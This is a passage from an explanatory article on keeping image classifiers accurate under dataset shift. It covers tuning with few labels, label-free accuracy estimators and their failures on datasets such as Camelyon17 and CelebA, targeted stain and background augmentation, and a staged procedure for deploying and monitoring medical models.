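
Tuning with a hundred test labels usually came within a point of the best configuration and never fell more than 3.8 points short. Tuning on another shifted dataset did at least as well in 17 of 30 cases, but it was riskier, producing failures such as EATA's 14.60%.

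Settings that work for a short time can also fail later. When Cygert and colleagues went through the test images ten times, TENT with settings tuned on another dataset scored 28.68% on a set of corrupted small images, compared with 60.36% for its best configuration. A hospital system might process images for years, so a brief trial of an adapting network is weak evidence of its long-term accuracy.

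### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. One uses a confidence threshold:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labeled validation data, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of the validation images exceed.
3. Count how many of the new images exceed the same level, say 78%.
4. Use 78% as the estimate of accuracy on the new data.

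This works only if a given confidence level corresponds to about the same accuracy on both sets of data. If the network is confidently wrong on the deployment data, the estimate will be too high.

Another method measures how often pairs of networks, drawn from a group of several, make the same prediction. Where the accuracy-on-the-line pattern holds, this agreement rate often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so people can fit the line from agreement and use it to convert known accuracy on the original data into an estimate for the new data. If the fitted line is 1.5 times the original figure minus 55 points, a network with 90% accuracy on the original data should get about 80% on the new data.

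Yu and colleagues tested ten such estimators on 29 datasets, with 1,444 trained networks. They measured whether each estimator put the networks in the right order, and counted a rank correlation above 0.7 as effective:

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective estimators, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photos) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
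| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The estimators did best on artificial corruptions, which researchers had most often used to test them. On Camelyon17, someone who picked a network by agreement would tend to get one of the worse ones.

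In the CelebA training data, most people with blond hair are women. Networks learn this link and confidently label blond men as not blond, so their confidence is highest where it should be low. The estimators worked much better when Yu and colleagues tested them on single categories of another dataset that had no such link. Small test sets also contribute, since the CelebA group has only 180 images. But random error alone would push correlations toward zero, so it can't easily explain strongly negative ones.

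A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct accuracy figure. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for estimating that figure. MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each predicted category, which matters when one category is rare, because a single adjustment mostly fits the common ones. It then averages the results of several ways of measuring confidence.

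Across three classification tasks, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For a skin-lesion classifier tested on seven outside datasets, the average error was 3.9 points. Its estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.8 points, which is too inaccurate to judge whether a medical system misses too many patients. The tests also used different combinations of confidence measures for different tasks, so a new user who has to guess the right combination may get larger errors.

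MOVAL is designed for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. The MOVAL paper warns that the method may fail if the patient population changes, if doctors define the labels differently, or if the model's confidence no longer indicates whether it is correct. Ruling out the last problem requires some labels from the new data.

### Training for a known difference

If a team knows how the new data will differ, it can add that variation to the training data. In Camelyon17, hospitals stain their tissue slides slightly differently, and in the three training hospitals the colors happen to be related to the labels. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues randomly varied the stain colors during training (*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, 2023). Accuracy at a new hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods they tried, including generic image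 alterations and methods from DomainBed.

Their theory explains why more images from the same hospitals may not be enough. In a linear model with *D* training domains and *p* features that vary between domains, the average excess error on new domains is at least

*K*(1 − *D*/*p*)

even with unlimited images from each, where *K* depends on how strongly the useful features vary. With three hospitals and 100 such features, 97% of *K* remains. Randomizing the misleading features reduces the number that the model has to sort out.

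Some of what varies between domains is useful, so randomizing all of it would be a mistake. The background in a wildlife camera's photos includes irrelevant details, such as the position of a tree, but it also shows the habitat, which helps identify the animal. When Gao and colleagues cut out animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from any camera, a score that weights every species equally rose from 30.2% to 34.7% on new cameras. It rose to 36.5% when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species.

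The benefit is smaller for a network that is already robust. With a large version of CLIP, varying the stain colors raised accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1% but lowered accuracy on data from the training hospitals from 99.5% to 99.4%. Someone who validated only on the training hospitals would therefore have rejected the network that was more accurate at the new one.

### A procedure for deployment

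These results support the following steps:

1. List the ways in which the new data will differ, and vary those features in training while leaving useful ones alone.
2. Use held-back training data to remove poor configurations, then hold out whole domains to choose a few finalists. If two are nearly tied, prefer the more strongly regularized one.
3. Train each finalist with several seeds and run stress tests that imitate the expected changes, since networks with equal validation scores can respond very differently.
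4. Label at least 100 random examples from the new site and use them to choose the network. Label a second sample to measure its accuracy, because the winning score on the first will tend to be too high.
5. Run the network at the new site without acting on its outputs, then use it at that one site, and expand only if it stays above an accuracy level fixed in advance.
6. Keep labeling random samples after release, and use label-free estimates as an additional warning between samples.

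Validation at a few hospitals can't reveal every problem at the next, so a staged release is reasonable, although none of the studies above tested one. Starting with a small release limits the harm while people collect labels. If the network adapts itself, the trial should be long enough to expose gradual failure, and the team should keep the original weights to restore if needed.

For the warnings in step 6, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend manual review or labeling more data when estimated accuracy falls below the acceptable level, when confidence measures disagree strongly, or when the predicted mix of categories changes substantially.

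Weekly samples of 100 labeled predictions are enough to catch a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a network starts at 90% accuracy, and the team investigates whenever fewer than 85 predictions in a sample are right. The team would investigate without cause in about 4% of weeks. If accuracy fell to 80%, each weekly sample would have an 87% chance of revealing the drop. A drop confined to a small group of patients is much harder to detect, because a group that makes up 5% of patients contributes only about five labels a week. The team would need to sample such groups separately.
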